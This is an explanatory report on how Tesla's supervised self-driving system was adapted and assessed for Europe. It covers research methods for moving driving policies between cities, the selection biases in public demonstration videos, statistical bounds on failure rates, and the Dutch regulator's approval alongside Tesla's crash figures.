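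A developer may not need local drives to adapt a system to written traffic rules. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* briefly reviews a method called LLaDA, in which a language model uses the local traffic code to correct plans that break it. This method is better suited to enforcing a ban on turning at a red light than to choosing a smooth path through an oddly shaped junction.

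### Choosing which scenes to label

Recording video costs much less than processing and labelling it, so RoCA includes a way to choose the most useful scenes. It collects 7,168 typical paths from human drives and learns a numerical description of the situation that goes with each. For a new scene, it measures the similarity to each stored situation and combines the stored paths accordingly. The result is more uncertain when the scene is less similar to the stored situations.

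With a single stored situation, and ignoring measurement noise, the uncertainty is

*σ*² = 1 − *k*²

where *k* is the similarity, from 0 for unrelated situations to 1 for identical ones. A scene with a similarity of 0.9 has an uncertainty of 0.19, and one with a similarity of 0.3 has 0.91. The full method does the same calculation with 64 stored situations at once. Engineers then label the scenes with the highest values.

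Yasarla and colleagues compared this with a random choice, using ordinary fine-tuning of the Boston policy in both cases:

| Share of Singapore training scenes | Path error, random choice | Path error, most uncertain | Collisions, random choice | Collisions, most uncertain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.904 m | 0.904 m | 0.174% | 0.174% |
| 5% | 0.891 m | 0.828 m | 0.198% | 0.192% |
| 10% | 0.839 m | 0.815 m | 0.201% | 0.172% |
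| 15% | 0.823 m | 0.793 m | 0.185% | 0.166% |
| 100% | 0.544 m | 0.544 m | 0.114% | 0.114% |

Training on the most uncertain 10% of scenes reduced the path error slightly more than training on a random 15%, so selecting scenes by uncertainty saved about a third of the labelling. Most of the improvement still came only with the full set. Training on just 5% of the scenes, however the researchers chose them, made collisions more frequent than using no local data. The differences are small, but they are a reason to retest a policy after a little local training instead of assuming it has improved.

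The method can miss concept shift, where a familiar-looking scene has a different rule, because it selects scenes that look different from the stored ones. A Belgian cycle street may resemble a Dutch one closely enough to get a low uncertainty, and engineers would then leave out clips that the policy needs. They would have to compare the two countries' traffic laws and add such scenes by hand.

RoCA can also use local images without a record of what the human driver did. It generates a path from the stored situations and trains the policy to match that path. In Singapore, this reduced the error from 0.791 to 0.711 metres. The stored paths come from the home country, so the method can help the policy recognise a familiar situation in unfamiliar surroundings but can't teach it a new rule.

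### Practising on a local map

The Boston–Singapore researchers developed a method called NOMAD, which replaces local human drives with practice in simulation:

1. They train a policy to imitate drivers in the home city.
2. They take a lane map of the new city, its speed limits and a rough figure for traffic density. On each piece of the map they place cars at random and give each car a goal.
3. The same policy controls every car. A car gains 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road.
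4. After each round, they adjust the policy to earn more points, with a penalty for departing from the original policy.
5. They save versions along the way and choose one to use.

The quantity that training maximizes is

*J* = *J*(points) − 0.08 × average of *D*(*π*₀, *π*)

where *D* measures how far the new policy *π* has moved from the original *π*₀. It is large when the new policy nearly rules out something that the original would often do. The policy therefore keeps human habits, such as smooth braking, unless they cost it points. Without the original policy to start from and stay close to, the cars nearly always reached their goals but moved less like human drivers.

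One adaptation took 72 hours of computing on an A100 graphics processor. The failure rate fell from 57.7% to 7.7% in Singapore and from 63.3% to 13.6% in Boston. In Singapore, the share of scenes in which a car left the road also fell, from 36.0% to 0.9%. All four cars in the scene with the head-on collision now kept right and reached their goals. The points include nothing for keeping right, so this behavior must come from the map, probably because the starting positions and goals follow its lanes.

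The researchers also trained a policy on human drives from Singapore and then let it practise there too. It was only modestly better than NOMAD, so the map and the practice provided most of the benefit that the drives would have. The drives covered 3,200 short scenes, however, and a much larger set might add more.

These scores don't show whether a policy that practises against copies of itself has learned the local priority rules. Two cars meeting at an unsigned junction need a common rule about who goes first, but any common rule earns the points. The cars could all give way to the left and never collide in practice, then cause a crash in Belgium, where drivers expect them to give way to the right. Developers would have to include the local rule in the scoring or add simulated drivers who follow it. The researchers mention that maps often omit kerbside parking and that local driving customs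 are hard to capture.

NOMAD solves only part of the problem for a camera-based system like Tesla's. The simulator would also have to produce images of the new city, or the policy would need a separate network to find the lanes and vehicles.

### Updating the policy during the drive

Fang and colleagues' test-time adaptation needs no preparation in the new country. For each new image:

1. The method calculates *L* = *H* + |*p*(planned) − *p*(actual)|². Here *H* is the average uncertainty of the detections, and the second term is the squared distance between the planned and actual positions.
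2. It adjusts a few thousand of SparseDrive's 86 million parameters to reduce *L*.
3. It limits each parameter to within 0.005 of a running average of its recent values, so that one strange image can't change the policy much.
4. It repeats the previous plan with the new parameters. If the planned position is now closer to the actual one, the change stays. Otherwise the method restores the old values.

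For a detection with probability *q*, the uncertainty is −*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*). It is 0.69 at a probability of 50% and 0.33 at 90%. Reducing it pushes the probability toward 0 or 100%, which helps if the network's initial prediction was right. If the network mistakes a foreign sign for a similar American one, the method can increase its confidence in the wrong label.

The position check is less useful when the system is driving. A human drove the car in the recordings, so its actual position shows what a local driver did a moment earlier, and the method learns a little from that driver at every step. When the system drives, the car goes roughly where the policy planned, so the check mainly confirms that the steering worked. If the policy plans a path into the wrong lane and the car follows it, the planned and actual positions agree, so the check does not reveal the mistake.

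The improvement of 10% to 36% in Singapore may therefore not carry over to a car that drives itself. Fang and colleagues ran closed-loop tests on ten simulated routes, and the driving score rose for all five policies, but those tests added noise to the images and did not involve a new city. The share of routes completed successfully did not rise for most of the policies. Where the researchers tried several settings, they reported the one with the best driving score.

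The method would fit supervised driving better if it learned only while the human was steering, because the car would then have a local example to follow. A regulator might still object because the policy on the road would no longer be exactly the version the maker had tested.

### Wayve's expansion

Wayve has moved a complete camera-based system between countries on real roads. The company claims that 500 hours of American driving, collected over eight weeks, brought the system close to the level it had reached in Britain. If the claim holds, a developer can adapt a system to a different driving side, signs and road layout in weeks.

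The strength of this result depends on how Wayve measured "close". If it counted interventions per kilometre, any wide, quiet roads in the American test would have improved the figure, and the system could match its British rate even if it drove worse on similar streets. Scores for particular tasks, such as unprotected turns, would be more convincing. Wayve ran and scored the tests itself, so outsiders would need the routes, the mileage and a record of every intervention in both countries to check the result.

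Wayve also claims that a model trained on data from several countries did better than one trained only on local data. This fits the argument that most scenes combine familiar parts, an idea that AnyD's design also relies on. But a dataset from several countries is usually larger than a local one, so only a comparison with equal hours of driving could separate the benefit of variety from that of volume.

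Wayve's roadshow has since covered more than 500 cities, but not all of them were zero-shot tests. Wayve had no earlier data from 14% of the 90 cities on its tour. At the same rate, about 70 of the 500 would have been new to it, though the true share may be higher or lower. Even a city without data may be in a country where Wayve had already trained, so only its streets would be new, not its signs or laws.

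NOMAD gives a cautious summary of Wayve's account of the roadshow. It says large models can drive without local data in cities that are similar enough to the training data, but Wayve still has to collect human drives where traffic behaves very differently. The number of cities visited doesn't show how different a city can be before Wayve needs local data. Wayve could show this by publishing the intervention rate for each city, along with the hours of data it had from that city and country.

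### What a drive proves after local training

In each of the eight European countries that Tesla lists separately, the company has recorded more hours of Golden Manual driving than the 500 that Wayve says it needed for America. Finland has the smallest total, and even at an average of 60 mph that driving would have taken about 630 hours. Tesla hasn't disclosed how much of its recorded driving in these countries it used for training.

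Spain illustrates the difficulty this creates. Tesla has reportedly driven 460,000 km of tests there. Its evidence file lists about 414,000 km of manual and assisted driving combined in Spain, so the larger figure may include both kinds of driving and some later trips. Either way, Tesla had many chances to find Spanish roundabouts or signs that the system handled badly and to fix the faults before customers encountered them.

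That is good for Spanish drivers. A smooth trip through Seville shows that the system works in Spain after extensive preparation, but it is much weaker evidence of how the system would perform in a country where Tesla has done little driving. As a developer uses more local data, the car drives better, but we can infer less from a successful drive about how it will perform in the next country.

In Singapore, the Boston-trained SparseDrive policy had an error of 0.904 metres with no local data and 0.544 metres with all of it. The lower figure is relevant to using the policy in Singapore after full local training. For predicting how it would do in a third city on the first day, the relevant figure is 0.904 metres. Quoting 0.544 metres as evidence of generalisation would make the policy appear far better prepared for an unfamiliar city than it was.

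Data from one country can still help in the next if the two have something in common. Practice in the narrow streets of Toledo should help in a Portuguese old town, where the right action is usually the same, but the system can't learn from it a Portuguese rule that Spain doesn't have. For the same reason, the European mileage that the Dutch authority considered could not show how the car would behave on Belgian cycle streets.

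A developer can get both a better car and stronger evidence by testing its system in a new country before training on local data. It would first drive a fixed version on varied roads there, before collecting any training data, and record every intervention. It would then train on data from other towns in that country and repeat the test on the original roads. The first result would show how well the system generalises, and the difference between the two would show what local data added. Tesla could have done this in each European country it entered. Where it has already trained on local drives, it can no longer run the first test with the current version, but it could use an older version from before that training.

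## What public demonstrations show

Tesla released films of its system on European roads long before drivers there could use it. The Driven's *Tesla takes FSD Supervised to Europe, but for passengers only* describes two from 2025, a two-minute film of the system on European roads posted in April and one of a drive through London posted in July. Passengers, journalists and owners have since added many more. Few of these films come with the distance driven or the number of attempts or interventions, so viewers can learn much more from them about what the system can do than about how often it fails.

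### Six demonstrations

The table covers Tesla's passenger rides, a press drive by the German magazine Auto Bild, films by the YouTube channels robot\*irl and Out of Spec Reviews, and two snow videos.

| Demonstration | Who drove | Who chose the route | Software | Length | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-alongs in Italy, France and Germany, from December 2025 | Tesla employees | Tesla chose the locations | 14.1.7 | Not reported | Not reported |
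| Auto Bild in Berlin, late 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | One |
| Cybertruck in Prague, November 2025 | robot\*irl | robot\*irl | 14.1.7, US version | Not reported | Not reported |
| Snow in Denmark | Not reported | Not reported | Version 14 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Ice track and public roads in North Carolina, early 2026 | Out of Spec Reviews | Out of Spec Reviews | 14.2.2.3 | Not reported | Not reported |
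| Snowy mountain roads, posted 7 October 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Four minutes | Not reported |

Tesla first planned to offer the ride-alongs for December 2025 only, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Lets Europe Test FSD From the Passenger Seat* (2025). It soon extended them to the end of March 2026. Tesla North's *Tesla’s FSD Wows Europe, Ride-Along Program Extended* describes passengers' footage of narrow village roads in Italy and mentions a ride for the mayor of Rome. In Düsseldorf, more than 200 people booked rides in a single car. EVwire lists 17 French locations for later rides, again with Tesla employees driving.

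The ride-alongs were less tightly controlled than an advertisement. Most passengers didn't work for Tesla and could film whatever happened on the road, and a Tesla manager encouraged them to record and share their rides. However, Tesla's German conditions, *Bedingungen für Ride-Along*, forbid any recording in which the safety driver can be seen or heard. This may be to protect the employee's privacy, but passengers who follow the rule can't show the driver's hands or feet. Passengers also agree not to post disparaging statements and to delete posts if Tesla makes a justified request. It is unclear whether "the car ran a red light" would count as disparaging, so a passenger who wants to avoid trouble may leave it out.

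In an account published by Tesla Mag, a Tesla owner who rode along in Paris called the car safer than most drivers in the city and said "a significant portion of the ride" needed no intervention. The rest presumably did need intervention, but the owner doesn't say how often.

Two second-hand accounts of Auto Bild's drive give different causes for the one correction. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) stuns Germany’s biggest car magazine* attributes it to a converted one-way route, and Zurilina, in *Auto Bild puts Tesla FSD Supervised through its paces in Berlin*, to altered lane markings. Both may describe the same roadworks, but an outdated map could explain the first version and a perception error the second. The car reached 140 km/h, so part of the drive was presumably on a motorway, where less can go wrong than on a city street, but neither account gives how much of the drive was on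 motorways. Zurilina also says that Tesla staged the drive as a demonstration.

The Prague film shows a Cybertruck in medieval lanes, construction zones and a cramped drive-through. Tesla North's *Tesla Cybertruck with FSD Impresses in Europe ‘Stress Test’* states that the truck ran American software without maps or any adaptation to Europe. If so, this is the closest of the six to a test on unfamiliar roads. Driving well without maps would be impressive, since Tesla tells owners in its manual that the system is more accurate with the latest map data. But Tesla North doesn't explain how anyone confirmed that the truck had no maps, and the American software may have been trained on roads outside the US.

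In the Danish film, a Model 3 drives around roundabouts with snow-covered markings and slows for an unsteady cyclist. Tesla Mag can only guess where it was filmed. At one point the car warned of reduced visibility on a side camera, slowed down and prompted the driver to pay more attention, which is how a system should respond to a partly blocked view. Tesla Mag interprets the long following distance as a sign that the system adapts to grip, but a policy that had only learned to be careful on white roads would also keep a long distance.

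Out of Spec Reviews left all-season tyres on its Model 3 to make the test harder. Reid (2026) reports in *Colorado men take a new Tesla Model 3 Premium out* that the car corrected slides on an ice-covered track without the driver touching the wheel, though stability control may have done much of the correcting. The car then coped with icy junctions, a motorway and a dummy pedestrian. The two testers judged, without measuring it, that the car handled low grip better than 99% of human drivers. Visconti points out in *FSD in a snowstorm* that an ice track is a controlled environment. Neither account mentions falling snow, despite the title of Visconti's, so the drive tested how the car handled low grip and hidden markings more than it tested the cameras.

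Tesla's video of October 2026 shows snow-covered mountain bends with the words "Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Engaged" on the screen. Lautier reports that the second clip comes from Switzerland, which was not among the eight countries that then allowed the system. A Tesla test driver was therefore probably at the wheel. Tesla had already done a lot of driving in Switzerland, so the clip may not show a zero-shot drive. The video also has no filming date. If Tesla shot it the previous winter, the car was running older software than owners had in October.

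### What a clean drive can prove

A single genuine film is enough to show that a system can perform a manoeuvre or that it can fail in a particular way. The clip from the Mangart road shows that Tesla's system can reverse for oncoming traffic. Johanna.be's clip of a car trying to overtake a cyclist shows that the system can fail on cycle streets.

A single failure disproves the claim that a system never fails, but testing whether it rarely fails requires counting successes as well as failures. For their 55% figure on speeding, the Belgian testers had to count the stretches where the car kept to the limit as well as those where it didn't. Wayve's count of cities on its roadshow leaves out failures, so, like a film of a drive without failures, it can't show how often the system fails.

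A clean drive does at least put an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose failures occur at random, on average *r* times per kilometre. The chance of driving *n* kilometres without one is e^(−*rn*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean drive would have had only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−*rn*) to 0.05 gives *rn* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

*r* ≤ 3/*n*

Two American drives show how the bound shrinks with distance. In *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Blew Me Away. I Still Wouldn't Buy It*, Hogan (2025) describes renting a Model Y and using the system for about 145 of 150 miles, intervening only to park or for fun. Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) reports that owner David Moss drove more than 2,700 miles from California to South Carolina with no interventions.

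| Drive without a failure | Distance | Highest rate still plausible, per 1,000 km |
|---|---:|---:|
| Four minutes at 40 km/h | 2.7 km | 1,100 |
| One hour at 40 km/h | 40 km | 75 |
| Hogan's rental | 233 km | 13 |
| Moss's trip | 4,345 km | 0.7 |

If Tesla's snow video shows driving at about 40 km/h, it covers 2.7 km. A car that fails once every 900 metres on average would still drive that distance without a failure one time in twenty, so the video doesn't rule out a rate of up to 1.1 failures per kilometre.

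The bound is valid only if the drive would have been counted whatever its result. Moss's trip doesn't meet this condition, because Tesla publicised it for having no interventions. If the true rate were one intervention per 1,000 km, a single attempt at that distance would have a 1.3% chance of success. With 100 attempts by different owners, the chance of at least one success would be 73%. Nobody knows how many owners have tried. Much of a coast-to-coast trip is also likely to be on motorways, which have little in common with an Alpine pass.

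A drive with a failure can be just as hard to interpret. If Auto Bild's route was 30 km long, one correction is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from one per 1,200 km to one per 5 km.

Demonstrations could still provide useful evidence about how often drivers have to intervene. If Tesla planned 300 km of driving on snowy passes in advance and completed it without an intervention, it could rule out a rate above one per 100 km. At 40 km/h, that would take seven and a half hours of filming. The distance should include several passes, because a system that gets round a bend once will probably get round it again.

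### Why deaths require so many more miles

Fatal crashes are too rare for any such exercise. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. If *R* is the chance of completing a mile without a failure, the chance of *n* clean miles is *Rⁿ*. The confidence *C* that the cars are at least this reliable is 1 − *Rⁿ*, so

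*n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln *R*

Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. With *C* at 95%, the formula gives 275 million miles without a death, the same answer as 3/*n*. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

The cars will have some failures, so Kalra and Paddock also worked out two more realistic targets:

| Event and human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without a failure to show a rate no higher | Miles to estimate the rate to within 20% | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
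|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deaths, 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries, 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes, 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

The last column assumes that the cars are 20% better and allows an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Tesla had driven about a million miles in Europe with the system on by the time of the Dutch approval. Even without any crashes, that distance would have been too short for the easiest target in the table.

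The RAND calculation is about test fleets, but owners drive much farther. At a million kilometres a day, Tesla's European users would drive 275 million miles in about 15 months. But that driving would test the system together with its supervising drivers, over several software versions and mostly on ordinary roads. If one kilometre in a thousand were on a snowy mountain road, users would need about 1,200 years to drive 275 million miles on such roads. The existing fleet figures don't show how the system performs there either, since Tesla acknowledges that its studies don't control for weather or road surface.

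### Choosing the best attempt

If only 30% of drives on a 2.7 km route are clean, the system fails once every 2.2 km on average. The chance that ten attempts all go wrong is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, so a film-maker who tries ten times has a 97% chance of getting at least one clean film. Ten attempts would take about 40 minutes of driving.

Given ten attempts, a good system that completes 95% of drives cleanly and a poor one that completes 30% would both almost certainly produce a clean film, so the film hardly helps viewers tell them apart. If the film-maker instead announced one drive in advance and published it whatever happened, the good system would be about three times as likely as the poor one to produce a clean film. With five announced drives, the good system would be more than 300 times as likely to complete them all cleanly (77% against 0.24%).

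There is no evidence that Tesla discarded any attempts for its October video. But without the number of attempts, nobody can apply the 3/*n* rule to it.

Cuts make it even easier to select good footage, because the film-maker needs only one good stretch from a longer recording. In 100 km of driving, the poor system would fail about 45 times, but about 13 of the stretches between failures would be long enough for a 2.7 km film. The October video joins at least two clips, so no single stretch lasts the full four minutes.

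Film-makers can also rehearse. If a town has 20 difficult junctions and the system fails at five of them, a route through four junctions picked at random avoids all five 28% of the time. A driver who has already tried all 20 can avoid them every time with the same software. Tesla rehearsed its 2016 self-driving video. Elluswamy testified in 2022 that the company had mapped the route in advance and that drivers had taken over during practice runs.

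Rehearsing a route before taking passengers along it is sensible for safety, but the final drive is no longer a fair sample of the system's driving. The same applies to the demonstration rides that Tesla says it gave to the authorities of almost all European countries (quoted in Schaal, 2025, *Tesla brings Full Self-Driving to Europe*). Officials can avoid this problem by choosing the routes themselves in trials such as those France announced in September (Euronews, 2026, *France tests Tesla self driving two months after calling it too risky*).

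### Corrections and near misses that viewers can't see

The driver may still be helping the car when the screen shows the system as "engaged". Braking switches the system off, but pressing the accelerator does not. EVDANCE's *Tesla FSD shows surprising defensive maneuvers in controlled stress test*, a post on a vendor's blog, describes a video in which another vehicle forced a Model 3 towards the edge of the road. The Model 3 steered onto the grass to avoid it while its driver was pressing the accelerator. In an ordinary video, a light press could hide the system's hesitation at a roundabout. A driver may also be able to correct the steering slightly without switching the system off.

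Drivers can also influence speed without touching a pedal, for example by lowering the European version's maximum-speed setting before a snowy bend. Viewers who see a car take the bend smoothly can't tell whether the policy or the driver chose the speed.

Viewers of a video also can't tell how close the car came to sliding. In a level bend with a radius of 60 metres and a friction coefficient of 0.2, a car uses 41% of the available grip at 25 km/h and 95% at 38 km/h. Both drives can look smooth, but at 38 km/h a slightly icier patch would make the car run wide. A camera facing forwards through the windscreen also won't show a cyclist whom the rear of the car nearly hits.

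A log of the car's speed and the driver's inputs would reveal more than a better camera.

### Do owners' videos solve the problem?

Supporters of the system can reply, with some justification, that the company's choice of what to show matters less now that so many independent owners film their own drives. Owners have published failures as well as successes, including some from when the system was still bad in snow. InsideEVs' *Watch Tesla FSD Beta Go Crazy On Snowy Roads* describes a drive in Detroit with version 10.69.25, in which the car headed for the kerb seconds after the driver, Toni Ezero, switched the system on. An Iowa owner drove the same loop twice with the still older version 10.8. InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Beta Version 10.8 Proves Useless On Snowy Road* reports that it did a great job in good weather but wandered off the road in snow. Because the route was the same, the snow is the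 obvious explanation.

By December 2025, owners were posting videos of snow drives with version 14 that went much better, according to the fan site TeslaMagz (2025). One owner, Dillon Loomis, drove a steep, unploughed hill with the system on summer tyres, with the system on winter tyres, and by hand, so viewers could compare them. If similar people with similar motives filmed the old and new versions, a change in what they chose to post is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The videos are therefore decent evidence that the system has improved in snow.

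They are poor evidence of how often it fails today, because owners select too. Let *f* be the share of all drives that include a failure, *a* the share of those drives that owners post, and *b* the share of clean drives that they post. Failures then make up this share of the posted videos:

*fa* / (*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*)

If 20% of drives include a failure, viewers could get very different impressions:

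| Failed drives posted | Clean drives posted | Failures among the videos |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 5% | 5% | 20% |
| 20% | 1% | 83% |

Having more videos reduces random error but not selection bias. If ten times as many owners filmed their drives, there would be ten times as many videos of each kind, and the percentages would stay the same.

It is unclear whether public videos over-represent failures or successes. Dramatic failures attract viewers, and heise's *Tesla FSD* describes critics posting failures while supporters post near-accidents that the system avoided. But owners who criticise the system can face hostility. InsideEVs reported that angry viewers attacked Ezero in the comments after he said the system wasn't tuned for snow. Tesla also publicises trips like Moss's.

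Some bad drives never become videos. The clip of the Mangart drive spread widely, but Slovenske novice also quotes Simon Šketa, a former journalist, whose drive reached the public only through that brief quote. He arrived at his office "badly frightened" after trying the system.

Tesla employees can see drives that nobody posts. According to heise, employees who review recordings and logs said the system doesn't reliably recognise school buses and has growing problems with emergency vehicles, construction sites and people on crossings. Their sample is probably biased towards failures, since their job is to find things to improve.

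The more useful independent films show routine drives. CleanTechnica's *45-Minute Tesla Full Self Driving (Supervised) Test Drive* (2024), one of a weekly series, shows an unedited drive with three interventions. Three interventions in 45 minutes are compatible with a rate of anywhere from 0.8 to 12 an hour. That range is wide, but it is a real estimate if the testers would have published the drive however it went. A year of weekly drives with the same software and the same intervention rate would yield 156 interventions and narrow the margin to about 16% either way.

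### What a demonstration should disclose

None of the six demonstrations comes with enough information for a reliable failure rate. To count as evidence of one, a demonstration should disclose:

- the software version, the filming date, and whether the developer trained on recordings from the area;
- who drove, who supplied the car, and who chose the route and when;
- every attempt, including rehearsals and drives that the film-maker abandoned;
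- the distance on each type of road, with the visibility, the road surface and the tyres;
- every human input, including the accelerator, small steering corrections and changes to the maximum speed;
- uncut video of the road, the screen, and the driver's hands and feet;
- what the film-maker decided, before setting off, to count as a failure, and whether they had promised to publish the result in any case.

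## Crash statistics and regulators' tests in Europe

A regulator can ask for the record of every test drive, including the ones that went wrong. The Dutch regulator, RDW, had such records when it approved Tesla's system on 10 April 2026, but it has published almost none of the results. Most of the detailed crash figures that Tesla has published come from North America.

### What RDW tested

RDW says it assessed the system for more than 18 months. Its staff tested for over 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads and completed more than 1,000 test runs. The tests covered busy city traffic, many types of road and sometimes "extreme" weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system on. Most of that distance must have come from Tesla's own test cars, since covering it in 3,000 hours would take an average speed of 600 km/h. RDW audited how Tesla collected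 the data, and its own experts checked Tesla's statistical analysis.

RDW compared Tesla's test cars with recent Teslas that did not have the system. This is a sensible baseline because both groups have modern safety equipment. But trained operators drove the test cars and ordinary owners presumably drove the others, which may explain some of any difference.

The authority's own testing was long enough to show how often the car misreads a sign or hesitates at a roundabout, but far too short to measure a crash rate. Even if the testers had driven for all 3,000 hours at 50 km/h, they would have covered only 150,000 km.

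RDW has not published its pass marks, the number of interventions or any results by road type. "Extreme" weather could mean snow or heavy rain, and RDW does not say how many runs took place in either. In April RDW called the system safer than other driver assistance systems, and in June "at least as safe". In neither statement did RDW compare the system with a person driving unaided.

RDW says manufacturers' commercially sensitive information limits what it can release. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* describes emails in which Tesla pressed for confidentiality, including one from April 2025 asking RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a certain document. RDW denies withholding anything at Tesla's request. Oliver Carsten, a transport-safety professor at the University of Leeds who has helped to draft European rules on automated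 driving, told Reuters he saw no reason why the test details couldn't be public. His view is reasonable, because a table of distances, interventions and collisions on each type of road would reveal very little about how Tesla's network works.

### 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents"

In June, RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands with the system "without any relevant incidents". By the 3/*n* rule, the rate of such incidents is probably no higher than one per 8 million km.

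RDW does not define "relevant" in its statement, and Tesla's figures suggest that the word excludes some collisions. According to Tesla North's *Tesla’s Self-Driving Software Just Beat Human Drivers in the Netherlands* (2026), Tesla claimed 3.5 times fewer collisions with the system than in manual driving on Dutch roads between 10 April and 5 June. Tesla could not have calculated this ratio without counting at least one collision involving the system, and since it reported none on motorways, that collision happened on another road. RDW may have left it out because it was minor or because someone else was at fault.

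The bound is also an average over Dutch roads in spring. If 5% of the distance was on narrow old streets, the bound for those streets is weaker, at one incident per 400,000 km. There is no bound for Alpine passes or snow, because the Netherlands has no mountains and the cars drove from April to June.

RDW continues to monitor the system and now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. It can investigate further or impose measures on Tesla. The monthly reports will eventually cover a winter, but the public will learn from them only if RDW publishes more than one sentence about them.

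### The American figures that Tesla showed to regulators

Soon after the Dutch approval, a Tesla policy manager sent Swedish officials a presentation claiming that Teslas using the system travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) reports the figures behind this claim. Cars using the system had 715 major collisions in over 3.6 billion miles, or one every 5.1 million miles. Tesla put the US average at one every 699,000 miles.

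Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* explains that Tesla's rate covers crashes that triggered an airbag, while the national rate includes far less severe ones. If, for illustration, half of the crashes in the national rate were severe enough to trigger an airbag, the comparable US average would be one crash every 1.4 million miles, and Tesla's advantage would fall from a factor of 7.3 to 3.7.

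A new Tesla would probably crash less often than the average car on North American roads even if its owner never switched the driving system on. The average car there is 12.6 years old, according to Tesla's evidence file, and many cars of that age lack automatic emergency braking.

Tesla also claimed in its presentation that the system could have saved 32,000 lives and prevented 1.9 million injuries. Researchers told Reuters that this assumes replacing every vehicle in the country, including lorries and motorcycles, with a Tesla at least seven times safer. Ten of the eleven independent researchers Reuters consulted considered Tesla's figures misleading marketing, according to newmobility.news' *Reuters* (2026).

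Tesla did not respond to Reuters. On its website, Tesla argues that the most valid comparison is with manually driven Teslas, because both groups use the same equipment to record crashes. It calls US government data the best available source for comparing its cars with those of other makers. Tesla's argument for comparing with manually driven Teslas is a good one, but the factor of seven comes from a different comparison.

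Tesla made that better comparison in the evidence file for its European application, using manually driven Teslas with the same active safety features. The file covers North America in 2025 and separates four classes of road. "Arterial" roads carry through traffic, "urban collectors" include busy town streets, and "local access" roads mainly serve the addresses on them. The motorway reduction in the last column comes from ecomento's *Tesla veröffentlicht FSD-Sicherheitsdaten für Europa* (2026) and the other figures from Tesla:

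| Road class | Share of miles with the system | Share of manual miles | Reduction in major collisions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Motorways | 63% | 46% | 45% |
| Arterial roads | 11% | 10% | 69% |
| Urban collectors | 22% | 33% | 50% |
| Local access roads | 4% | 11% | 40% |

A 45% reduction means that manually driven cars crashed 1.8 times as often. With this fairer baseline, the ratio ranges from 1.7 to 3.2 across the four classes, less than half the claimed factor of seven. The advantage is smallest on local roads, which most resemble the streets of an old European town.

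Basenor's *Tesla Drops Massive FSD Safety Dataset Ahead of Oct 6 EU Vote* (2026), a post on an accessory seller's blog, presents these percentages as European results, but they come from American roads and American software. EVXL's *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds* (2026) points out that RDW evaluated a different version of the software.

It is unclear how much the presentation influenced anyone. RDW told Reuters that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics", and a Swedish investigator said his agency looks beyond headline figures. But a Greek regulator cited data "from the other side of the Atlantic" when explaining why Greece aimed to approve the system. The Greek ministry would not say whether the data came from Tesla.

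### The European crash figures

On 1 September 2026, Tesla claimed that cars using the system had 4.1 times fewer collisions than manually driven Teslas in the five European countries that then allowed it. Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote* reports that cars using the system had three collisions on motorways and nine on other roads over more than 100 million km between April and August. Manually driven Teslas had 137 on motorways and 490 on other roads.

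Tesla published its evidence file on the same day, but the file does not support the 4.1 figure. DonanımHaber's *Tesla'dan Avrupa'da FSD hamlesi* notes that all its data date from before April. Reuters' report of the new figures doesn't give the distance driven manually, how the kilometres were split by road type, or the definition of a collision.

A rough reconstruction is still possible. If 4.1 is simply the ratio of collisions per kilometre, the manually driven cars covered about 1,270 million km. In Tesla's July figures, 64% of the distance with the system was on motorways. Tesla's evidence file puts the motorway share of manual driving in Europe at 45% in 2025. If both shares also applied to the September figures, the result would be:

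| | Motorways | Other roads | All roads |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Distance with the system (million km) | 64 | 36 | 100 |
| Collisions with the system | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Manual distance (million km) | 573 | 701 | 1,274 |
| Collisions in manual driving | 137 | 490 | 627 |
| Manual rate divided by the system's rate | 5.1 | 2.8 | 4.1 |

At the collision rates for manual driving, the system's mix of roads would have produced about 40 collisions, 3.4 times the 12 the system had. Its larger share of motorway driving therefore accounts for some of the advantage, but not most of it. Because there were only 12 collisions, the plausible range for that ratio is wide, from about 1.9 to 6.5.

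The small numbers also explain why Tesla's claimed safety ratio has changed. It was 3.5 in June, for the Netherlands alone. *Tesla Says FSD Supervised Is 5.2x Safer Than Manual Driving in EU* (Thai, 2026) reports a ratio of 5.2 over 65 million km in July. Tesla had counted six collisions by then and counted another six over roughly the next 35 million km, but this increase in the collision rate could easily be chance.

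Drivers also choose when to use the system, a problem that a larger sample would not remove. If an owner switches it off in fog or before a difficult junction, those kilometres and any crash on them count as manual driving. Besides weather and road surface, Tesla's fleet studies don't control for traffic density, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Tesla's evidence file describes the results as associations rather than proof that the system caused the difference. The September announcement, as Reuters and ecomento report it, does not include this caveat.

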